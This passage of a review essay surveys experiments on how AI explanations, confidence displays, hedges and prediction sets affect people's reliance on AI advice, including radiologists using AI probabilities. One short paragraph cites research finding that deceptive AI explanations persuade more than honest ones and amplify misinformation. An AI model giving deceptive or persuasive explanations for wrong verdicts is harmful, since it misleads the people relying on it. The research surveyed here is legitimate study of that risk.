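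These experiments are good evidence that overreliance responds to effort and reward, but weaker evidence about which explanations would work outside a maze. The drawn route exposed every error, whereas a real AI can give plausible reasons for a wrong verdict. The account is also flexible enough to accommodate almost any null result. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the drawn route would help on the medium mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. For the results of Bansal and colleagues, they suggested that the reviews were too easy to judge alone and the logic explanations too complicated. Both suggestions may be true, but they were made after the results were known. A fair test would measure the effort of the task and the effort of checking before anyone knew whether the explanation had helped, and the choice between credits and explanations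 is one way to do that.

### Can the explanation verify the verdict?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the verdict. Whether it accurately describes the AI's reasoning matters much less. They compare the maze to an NP-complete problem in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check even though nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The AI does the long search, and the person only has to follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

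A highlighted word in a review usually doesn't let the reader check the AI's verdict. Suppose a film review begins by saying that the special effects "wowed" the writer and ends by calling the film terrible. If an AI labels the review positive and highlights "wowed", the highlight may accurately show what the AI relied on. But the reader can't tell that the verdict is wrong without reading the rest of the review, which they would have had to do without the AI. Highlighting can work when the highlighted text is enough to answer the question, as when a passage from a trusted source says that Einstein was born in Ulm.

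Checking an explanation can also show that the AI's reason is bad without showing that its answer is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, a different route might still lead to the same exit, so the person may have to solve the maze after all. For some questions, even a correct explanation of the AI's answer isn't enough. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits in which the person has to find the nearest one. They conjecture that drawing the shortest route to the AI's chosen exit would help little, because the others might be nearer, while drawing the shortest routes to all three would help. And some verdicts can't be verified when they are given. No explanation can establish whether a defendant will reoffend, because part of what determines the outcome isn't in the file.

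Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification and the team didn't beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team beat both. In the other three, including both types of task used by Bansal and colleagues, the team beat both without verifiable explanations, but it also beat both when the person saw only the AI's verdict and confidence.

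The pattern has no exceptions, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the studies' results were known. Some of their judgements are debatable. For example, two studies gave people reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld count the reasons as verifiable only in the study where they were interactive. This may be correct, since people can ask for more detail in an interactive explanation. Still, the table would have been more convincing if independent raters who didn't know the results had classified the studies.

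The two accounts overlap a good deal, because an explanation that makes a verdict easier to verify also lowers the effort of checking. They differ mainly on motivation. If people weigh effort against reward, a larger bonus should reduce overreliance even when the explanation is useless, because they will work harder on the case itself. Fok and Weld's claim is about the explanation, which a bonus can't make more informative.

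### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that prose explanations helped a lot on one kind of reasoning task and not at all on another. The participants in its three studies were university students in science and engineering, who earned 10 shekels for each right answer.

Two of the studies used RAVEN puzzles, in which a person chooses which of eight panels completes a patterned grid of shapes. In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's verdict and could revise both, and finally saw an explanation and could revise both again. For half of the study, the explanation was a few lines of prose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. For the other half, it was a heatmap showing which parts of the picture most affected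 the answer of DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles.

People were more confident after the explanation than after the verdict, but no more accurate. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after the verdict and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed after the verdict (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. No group got another look at the puzzle without an explanation, so part of the rise in confidence could have come from reconsidering the answer. People had also answered twice before seeing the explanation, which may have made them less willing to change their answer.

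Cohen and colleagues note that people stayed well below the AI's past accuracy, which the screen showed as about 76%. But this comparison makes the students look more stubborn than they were. The published percentages imply that when a student's first answer differed from the AI's, following the AI would have been right in only 108 of 206 trials (52%).

In the second study, 100 students, split into five equal groups, each solved ten puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten. One group had no help and answered 24.6% correctly. The other four groups saw the AI's verdict, either alone or with prose, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option, and answered between 53.5% and 60.5% correctly. The group shown probabilities scored highest, but the differences among these four groups could easily be due to chance. A simulated form of selective automation scored higher than any group, at 69.5%.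 It used the AI's answer when the AI's two highest probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise used the answer of a student who had seen the probabilities.

The third study used ten LSAT questions and 80 students, again with 20 in each group and an AI that was right on 60%. The AI was ChatGPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. Here prose made a large difference:

| Task and display | Right overall | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong |
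|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, verdict with AI prose | about 57% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles, verdict with probabilities | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic, verdict alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic, verdict with AI prose | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic, verdict with expert prose | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic, verdict with probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

(The figure marked "about" is calculated from the other two in its row.)

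On the logic questions, AI prose raised accuracy by 24 points over the verdict alone and was the only display with which people beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. By the identity for team accuracy, 16 of those points came from people getting more questions right where the AI was right, and eight from people getting more right where it was wrong. Designers hope explanations will improve both, but this is rare. People still missed more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

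The sample is small but large enough to support the 24-point gain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a difference between two groups of 20 has a margin of error of about 12 points. The seven-point advantage of expert prose over the verdict alone could easily be chance, and the study could have missed a real benefit of five or ten points on the puzzles. The measure of error recovery on the logic questions uses only four wrong verdicts per person. The paper also gives exactly the same test statistic for differences in recovery as for differences in accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them. No group answered the logic questions unaided, so the study doesn't show whether the verdict alone helped or harmed.

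Another problem with the puzzle comparisons is that the AI varied with the display. Claude wrote the prose, DCNet produced the heatmaps and probabilities, and the verdict-only group got five verdicts from each. The groups may also have solved different puzzles, because Cohen and colleagues chose ten for each display to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. Error recovery was lower with prose (16.2%) than with probabilities (37.5%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant and may have arisen because Claude's errors were more tempting.

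The probabilities also differed between the tasks. DCNet's were often spread over several options, which may have helped people see that the verdict was doubtful. ChatGPT-5's came from prompting the model for them, and were often very high for wrong answers. Neither set was calibrated, so the poor result for probabilities on the logic questions doesn't show whether calibrated ones would help.

### Do the two accounts predict this split?

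The effort account fits the prose results quite well. To check a written description of a visual pattern, a person has to translate it back into shapes and positions, much as the maze solvers had to trace a written list of moves. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so they are easier to compare. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar. Students earned the same amount for a right answer on both tasks, so the reward can't explain the difference.

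The heatmaps are harder to explain by effort alone, because they were visual, like the puzzles, and needed no translation. Fok and Weld's account explains them easily, because a heatmap shows where the network was sensitive but doesn't state a rule that a person could test. A prose explanation of a puzzle might state such a rule, but Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to give it the counts.

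Neither account obviously predicts that a language model's explanations would beat an expert's on the logic questions. The expert explanations came from the study by Bansal and colleagues. Fok and Weld had classed those explanations as not allowing verification, so their weak result is unsurprising. But for verifiability to explain the model's better result, the model's explanations would have to be verifiable in some way that the expert ones weren't.

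One possible reason is the prompt. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a short explanation of every answer option, including how it related to the argument, and showed students the output unedited. If students saw comments on all four options, they could compare them and notice that another answer was stronger. The earlier researchers instead wrote an argument in favour of each wrong option, in the same tone as the arguments for the right answers. Such an explanation offers little help to someone trying to catch an error.

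There is some evidence against this idea. Bansal and colleagues had shown one group explanations for the AI's top two answers to LSAT questions, and that group did no better than the one that saw only the verdict and confidence. Perhaps two options were too few, or perhaps ChatGPT-5 wrote clearer explanations. An experiment could separate these possibilities by using the same model and questions throughout and varying only how many options it explained. Until someone does that, both are untested, after-the-fact explanations of why the results differ.

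### Persuasive explanations of wrong verdicts

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so it is more important to know what happens when the answer is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written in a neutral, a persuasive and an extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the explanations and predicted from a short table of facts whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Its predictions were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. The researchers used cases where the prediction was the same in all three styles.

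The 320 participants each judged 20 cases of one kind and saw either the verdict alone or the verdict with one style of explanation. To encourage reading, the text appeared word by word and the answer buttons came up only at the end. The display had no significant effect on accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People did follow the AI more often when it gave explanations, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive styles may also have made people worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern, but here the comparison was a bare verdict, so the result can't be due to a confidence score having already given people the help an explanation would provide. The result also fits Fok and Weld's account, since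 nothing written about a student's study time and health can verify that the student passed.

As far as the experiment shows, GPT-4o's output was not deliberately misleading, and deliberate deception may be worse. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the result stated in its title and adds that such systems can amplify belief in misinformation.

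If explanations that sound good aren't the ones that help, developers could train models on people's decisions instead. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, where the task was to tell AI-written text from human-written text. They left out the verdict and had several leading language models write hints about what to look for in each text. On a public research website, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements with these hints and were right only 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised just 41.2% of the AI-written texts, although the models themselves are good at this task. Everyone in this phase saw hints, so the figure doesn't show whether the hints did harm or the task was too hard.

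Shu and colleagues used these judgements to train a small model that predicts how people will answer, given a text and a hint. They then trained another language model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints that lead to right answers. Its reward for a hint was

1 + log q, with a minimum of −5

where q is the predicted probability that a person who sees the hint answers correctly. A hint with q = 0.9 earns about 0.9, one with q = 0.5 earns about 0.3, and one with q = 0.1 earns about −1.3, so a misleading hint costs much more than an unhelpful one. In a randomised experiment with new hints, people were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. This was 8 to 12 points better than with hints from other methods, which included training the model to get the answer right itself and training it to write hints that an AI judge preferred.

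This is a real improvement, but it may not come from people judging the texts better. The model is rewarded when they answer correctly and is not penalised for giving the answer away. A hint to look for "personal, unpolished details" could work simply because readers infer from it that the author is human. They would then be following the model's implied verdict, and would be wrong whenever the model was. Splitting the results by whether Qwen itself would have classified the text correctly would show how much of the gain comes from this.

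## Does showing the AI's confidence help people know when to follow it?

People usually follow an AI more often when it shows high confidence than when it shows low confidence. But this often makes them little more accurate, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for them too. The clearest gains have come from hedged wording in a task where people could look up the answers, and from lists of candidate answers for images that the AI usually got wrong.

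### What confidence can add

If an aid marks the verdicts that are likely to be wrong, people can concentrate on those and accept the rest. This works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated and the person has knowledge the AI lacks about the doubtful cases.

Suppose an AI judges 100 cases, each with two possible answers. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 54 right, and 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 24 right. It is therefore perfectly calibrated and gets 78 right in total. Ana, working alone, is right on three quarters of both groups. If she follows the AI on the 90% cases and uses her own judgement on the 60% cases, she gets 54 + 30 = 84. Ben makes exactly the same mistakes as the AI, so he gets 78 whether he follows the AI or himself, and seeing its confidence doesn't help him. Carla is right on only 20 of the 60% cases. If she uses her own judgement on those and follows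 the AI on the rest, she gets 54 + 20 = 74, four fewer than if she had ignored the AI's confidence and always followed it.

When a question has two possible answers, a calibrated AI's confidence in its verdict is never below 50%. Someone with no other information should therefore accept even the verdicts it is least confident in.

Calibration isn't enough either. An AI that reported 78% confidence on all 100 cases would also be calibrated, but Ana couldn't use that number to decide when to follow it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that language models are better at estimating their average error rate than at identifying which answers are wrong. The usual measure of how well they identify wrong answers is the AUC, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 0.5. The paper puts typical values for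 factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which only the first condition holds. In it, 72 crowd workers predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made their own prediction, and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw a message that the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. The 40 cases were spread evenly over confidence levels from 50% to 100%, and the AI was right on 75% of them, as a calibrated AI should be. Workers alone were right on 65%.

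Without the message, workers adopted the AI's prediction about equally often at every confidence level, even though they learned the right answer after each case. With the message, they adopted it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. This held even for workers who had to choose without seeing what the AI had predicted. But their final accuracy did not improve.

The likely reason is that workers were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, including the lowest. When two parties disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so the AI must have been right in most of the disagreements at each level. Workers would therefore have done better, on average, by always switching to the AI's answer than by keeping their own whenever the AI was unsure. To do better than that, they would have had to recognise which disagreements they were right about.

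Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from the AI. This made no clear difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate with the other seven facts (83% on a test set, compared with 84% with all eight). The experiment was also small, with nine workers in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a gain of a few points.

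Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's verdict along with its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. But no group saw the verdict without the confidence, so showing the confidence may not have caused the improvement.

More recent results are also mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Explaining the uncertainty did not affect their confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

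### What readers infer from an answer's wording

Chatbots usually don't state their confidence as a number, so readers have to judge it from the prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the model's confidence readers miss as a result. They took each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then showed people the model's answer and explanation, without that number, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and PaLM 2 from Google, all now old.

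The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' internal confidence. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers chose questions spread over all levels of confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions, so a reader with a realistic idea of its usual accuracy could have looked overconfident.

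In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations from the model that were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and came in three lengths. People adjusted their estimates to the wording, but they also believed longer explanations more, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at picking out errors. This is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers, and these were no more accurate. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's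 answer would have been right 39% of the time. Like the workers predicting incomes, they could notice that an answer was doubtful but had no better answer to replace it with.

Wording still seems to be a problem in newer models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several studies of it, including 2025 work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models tend to sound helpful and decisive and so hedge too little.

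The wording an AI uses to express confidence has a good deal of influence on whether people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Nearly all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

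### Hedges when people can check

An answer that expresses doubt is more useful to someone who can look up the right one. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links, which the researchers chose so that four were right and four were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

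| Group | Right overall | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 58.4% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 80.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 77.6% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 74.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine points over unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that could be due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges still did no better than people without the AI, so the hedges mostly undid the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

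This result is odd because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random. A hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one, so the hedges can't have helped people by pointing to the errors. Rejecting more answers without checking them wouldn't have helped either, because the AI was right half the time and this would have spoiled as many answers as it corrected. The benefit must have come from people checking more, and it seems to have spread to answers without a hedge. Where the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group were right on 52.0% of hedged questions and 43.6% of unhedged ones, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so the pattern needs testing again.

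The same analysis suggests that random hedges would make people less accurate if the AI were better. Adding an impersonal hedge to an answer raised people's accuracy by 15.2 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points where it was right. If those effects stayed the same, impersonal hedges would stop helping once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, and first-person hedges once it was right more than about 74% of the time. People who had seen first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which might matter more to a company than how accurate they were.

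Hedges should work better when they mark the AI's actual errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by hedging only the turns where the AI was wrong. People accepted 34% of those turns, down from 59% without hedges, and accepted correct turns about as often as before. But a real system can't identify exactly which of its turns are wrong. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 69% of the hedged turns were errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of the correct turns hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Neither overall effect was statistically significant, but the direction suggests that hedging correct turns can do as much harm as hedging errors does good.

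### Matching the AI's confidence to the user's

People's own confidence also affects how they use advice. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of a student's initial confidence, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This is sensible if the person's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. But even a calibrated AI can mislead someone who combines its stated confidence with their own impression.

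For example, suppose an AI gives some loan applicants a 70% chance of repaying, and 70% of them do. If the AI gives too much weight to having a steady job, then among these applicants, those with steady jobs may repay only 60% of the time and the others 80%. Suppose the loan officer is also optimistic about applicants with steady jobs. If she approves applicants when both her own judgement and the AI's estimate are favourable, she will favour the group that is less likely to repay.

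Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez generalized this problem in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They call the AI's confidence aligned with the user's if the outcome never becomes less likely as both rise. Without alignment, even a rational user may be unable to find a good rule for combining the two. One remedy, a form of multicalibration, is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would show 60% when the officer was optimistic and 80% when she wasn't.

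*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with 703 people playing an online card game that let the researchers set the degree of alignment. People made better decisions when alignment was higher, and adjusting the AI's confidence by multicalibration improved both alignment and decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment makes the best decision rule quicker to learn when there are two possible outcomes.

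The remedy requires measuring the user's confidence, which can change when the AI displays its own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's confidence. The shift improved calibration for overconfident people who were more confident than the AI, and for underconfident people who were less confident than it. But overconfident people who were less confident than the AI became more overconfident. An adjustment based on how confident people were before they saw the AI may therefore no longer suit them after they have used it for a while.

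### Lists of possible answers

When there are many possible answers, an aid can show uncertainty by listing several. Such a list, called a prediction set, is built to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The usual method, conformal prediction, starts with cases whose answers are known and that the AI didn't train on. For each case, developers add up the AI's probabilities from the most likely answer down to the true one. They then find the total that is high enough to include the true answer in 95% of these cases. For a new case, the aid lists answers in order of probability until it reaches that total, so a clear photograph might get one label while a blurred one might get 50.

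The 95% is an average over cases, so it doesn't hold for each case separately. It also isn't guaranteed if new cases differ from those used to set the total.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared such sets with simpler displays. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels and earning 25 cents for each right answer. People saw no AI advice, the AI's top answer with its probability, its top ten with probabilities, or a 95% prediction set without probabilities. Twelve of the 16 images were degraded, for instance by blur or simulated snow. Overall accuracy was 41% without the AI and 63%, 64% and 66% with the three displays, but the averages hide large differences:

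| Images | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets (about 8 labels) | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Degraded, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Degraded, hard, shorter sets (about 30 labels) | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Degraded, hard, longer sets (about 91 labels) | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy degraded images, people did worst with the set. The AI's top answer was right on all of these images, so the extra labels could only distract people, and the set showed no probabilities from which they could see that the first label was almost certainly right. On hard ordinary images with shorter sets, people appeared to do best with the set, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. When the sets for such images grew to about 51 labels, accuracy fell to 52.8%.

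The set had its clearest advantage on hard degraded images, where the AI's top answer was almost never right. But on the subset of these images with longer sets, people without any AI were right 52.2% of the time. The set did not improve on that, and the other two displays appear to have made people less accurate. People were much more accurate than the AI on these images, so the best the aid could do was avoid misleading them. On the images with shorter sets, unaided people were right only 23.6% of the time, and the set nearly doubled that. Each group had only ten images, so other images could easily give a different result.

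The sets for the hard degraded images contained the right label 90% of the time, while the top ten contained it 60% of the time for one group and 20% for the other. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of adapting the list to the AI's uncertainty from the benefit of including the right answer more often. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that separated the two by comparing conformal sets with fixed-length lists built to contain the true answer at the same rate. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. The varying length seems to help, either because a short list is quick to use or because a long one shows people that the AI is unsure.

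*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is a well-defined best way to use a calibrated probability, but not a prediction set. Knowing that the true answer is probably one of five doesn't tell a person how to weigh those five against each other, or against an answer of their own that isn't listed. One way round this is to let people choose only from the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez in which this restriction made people more accurate than a free choice among 16 labels, provided the AI was well calibrated. But a person who knows the right answer can't give it when the set leaves it out.

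### Numbers, words or sets

None of these experiments compared numbers, words and sets on the same task, so the choice has to rest on where each one worked. For a yes-or-no question, a number is the natural choice, because a set could contain only one answer or both, which tells people less than a calibrated probability. The evidence that numbers improve decisions is strongest in the card game, where the researchers could fit the numbers to the players' own confidence.

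Hedges worked best when people could search for the answer and the AI was often wrong. They would be a poor choice for an accurate AI that can't identify which of its answers are doubtful. Sets worked best when there were many possible answers and the AI's first choice was usually wrong but the set still included the right one. This is probably because recognising the right label in a short list is easier than finding it among a thousand. When the AI's first choice is nearly always right, showing that answer with its probability is better than showing a set.

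## How do people combine an AI's probability with what they know?

People often combine the two badly. They tend to give the AI's probability too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they may count information twice when they and the AI have both used it. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, these errors cancelled out the benefit of an AI that was more accurate than most of them. In a fact-checking experiment, accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's probability for those cases added almost nothing.

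### Combining two probabilities

Suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms have an infection. A doctor examines one of them and puts the chance at 70%, and an AI puts it at 80%. What the doctor should now believe depends on what the AI based its figure on.

If the AI used entirely separate information from the doctor's, she should multiply the two odds, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information. Her 70% is odds of 7 to 3 and the AI's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 28 to 3, or about 90%. But if the AI had already used everything she knows, her own figure adds nothing and the right answer is 80%.

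"Separate" here means independent given the truth. The doctor and the AI will tend to agree because both are partly right about who is infected. But among infected patients alone, or uninfected patients alone, knowing the doctor's impression should not help predict the AI's probability. Correlation neglect means treating shared information as independent, which here leads to an answer of 90% when the right answer is 80%.

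The error can be far larger than ten points. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean an 83% chance if they are independent. If the AI just repeats the doctor's flag, the chance is still 6.5%.

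People can also give one source too much or too little weight. Economists describe this with a formula that David Grether introduced in 1980:

log odds of the final belief = b × AI's evidence + d × log odds from one's own information

The AI's information should multiply the odds by some number, and the AI's evidence is the logarithm of that number. In the infection example, the number is 4 if the AI's information is separate. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own information, which is called automation neglect. If b is larger than d, they give it too much, which is called automation bias.

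### An accurate AI that didn't help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured both kinds of error in 227 professional radiologists. They recruited most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 from a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, clouding in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

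The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and received only the image. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The radiologists assessed every patient, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%.

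Some radiologists saw different patients in each condition. Others read the same patients with and without the AI, which let the researchers see how each radiologist revised their judgement of a particular patient. One of these groups waited at least two weeks between readings so that the radiologists would forget their earlier reading.

The radiologists had a good deal to gain from the AI. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a patient with the condition than to one without it, was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its probabilities and the radiologists' own reached 0.88. But radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities came no closer to the expert panel on average, even though the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. They also took about 4% longer per patient.

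The clinical history reduced the average error by 4%, which suggests that radiologists normally have useful information that the AI lacks. However, the expert panel that set the standard had also seen the history, so part of the improvement may come from giving participants the same information as the panel.

The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. The AI improved the assessments of radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but worsened the assessments of those who would have been confident that the condition was absent. Someone who follows Bayes' rule with correct beliefs can't do worse on average with more information, since they could always disregard it, so the radiologists must have been making some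 error in how they used the AI's probability.

### How advice can make judgement worse

Agarwal and colleagues estimated Grether's weights from the radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, about a quarter of what it should have had, and their own information a weight of 0.88. In the best-fitting model, they treated the AI's information as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

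Underweighting the AI can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who adjusts their estimate in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. Correlation neglect, however, can shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

For example, suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts this patient's chance at 50%. The AI's estimate, which already accounts for the shadow and everything else she noticed, is 35%. She should lower her estimate to 35%. But if she treats the AI as an independent source, she will compare its 35% with the usual 20% and take it as further evidence of disease. She would then raise her estimate to 68% if she gave the AI full weight, or to 55% if she gave it a weight of 0.26.

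Agarwal and colleagues checked whether real judgements fitted this account. In 22.5% of assessments, correlation neglect should have moved the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI raised the average error in this group by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In another 25.1%, it should have moved the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI lowered the error by 0.095. The theory makes no firm prediction for the remaining half, where the AI raised the error by 0.032. Their fitted model gets the direction right in all three groups but predicts much smaller effects, and almost none in the largest group. Correlation neglect is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

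Amin and colleagues put the problem in a more general form. When performance is measured by squared error, the change that advice makes is

value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

Advice does harm when the penalty is larger. How often this happens depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

Suppose a person estimates a quantity by averaging ten equally reliable clues and knows nothing else about it. An AI averages five clues, four of which the person already has. If the person treats all five as new, the four shared clues get double weight. If the average squared error from a single clue is 1, the person's error is 0.100 alone and 0.102 with the AI, but counting each clue once would reduce it to 0.091. A stronger AI with ten clues, eight of them shared, reduces the person's error to 0.090 despite the double counting,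 lower than either achieves alone. But if the AI has twelve clues, including all of the person's ten, its error alone (0.083) is lower than that of a person who uses it and still double counts (0.087).

In Amin and colleagues' model, even a weak AI helps if its information overlaps little with what the person knows. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm, a stronger one helps, and an even stronger one should decide alone. With very high overlap, having a person decide with AI advice is never the best choice. They argue that the overlap stays about the same as AI models improve, as long as the models keep using the same kinds of information. If an AI gained access to patients' clinical histories, for example, its information would overlap more with what radiologists know.

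Unlike the radiologists, the people in this model give the AI full weight. In the example of the shadow, underweighting the AI kept the radiologist's mistake small. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them to allow for the overlap could therefore make some of their judgements worse.

Agarwal and colleagues found that, because of these errors, showing radiologists the AI's probability was rarely the best use of it. They calculated the best way to divide cases of lung clouding between radiologists and the AI, given the AI's probability, the cost of a radiologist's time and the harm from a missed diagnosis. When they treated a missed diagnosis as very harmful, the best policy involved radiologists in 51% of cases, but in most of those they decided without seeing the AI's probability. If radiologists had followed Bayes' rule, the best policy would have shown them the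 probability much more often.

### Choosing what to show from a single curve

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) proposes a way to choose what to show people without first working out which errors they make. The method needs a single curve, V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. For example, if an AI gives many statements a 70% chance of being true, V(0.7) is the share of those statements that people correctly classify as true or false. Private knowledge, effort and errors of reasoning all affect V(x), but the designer only needs to know the curve itself.

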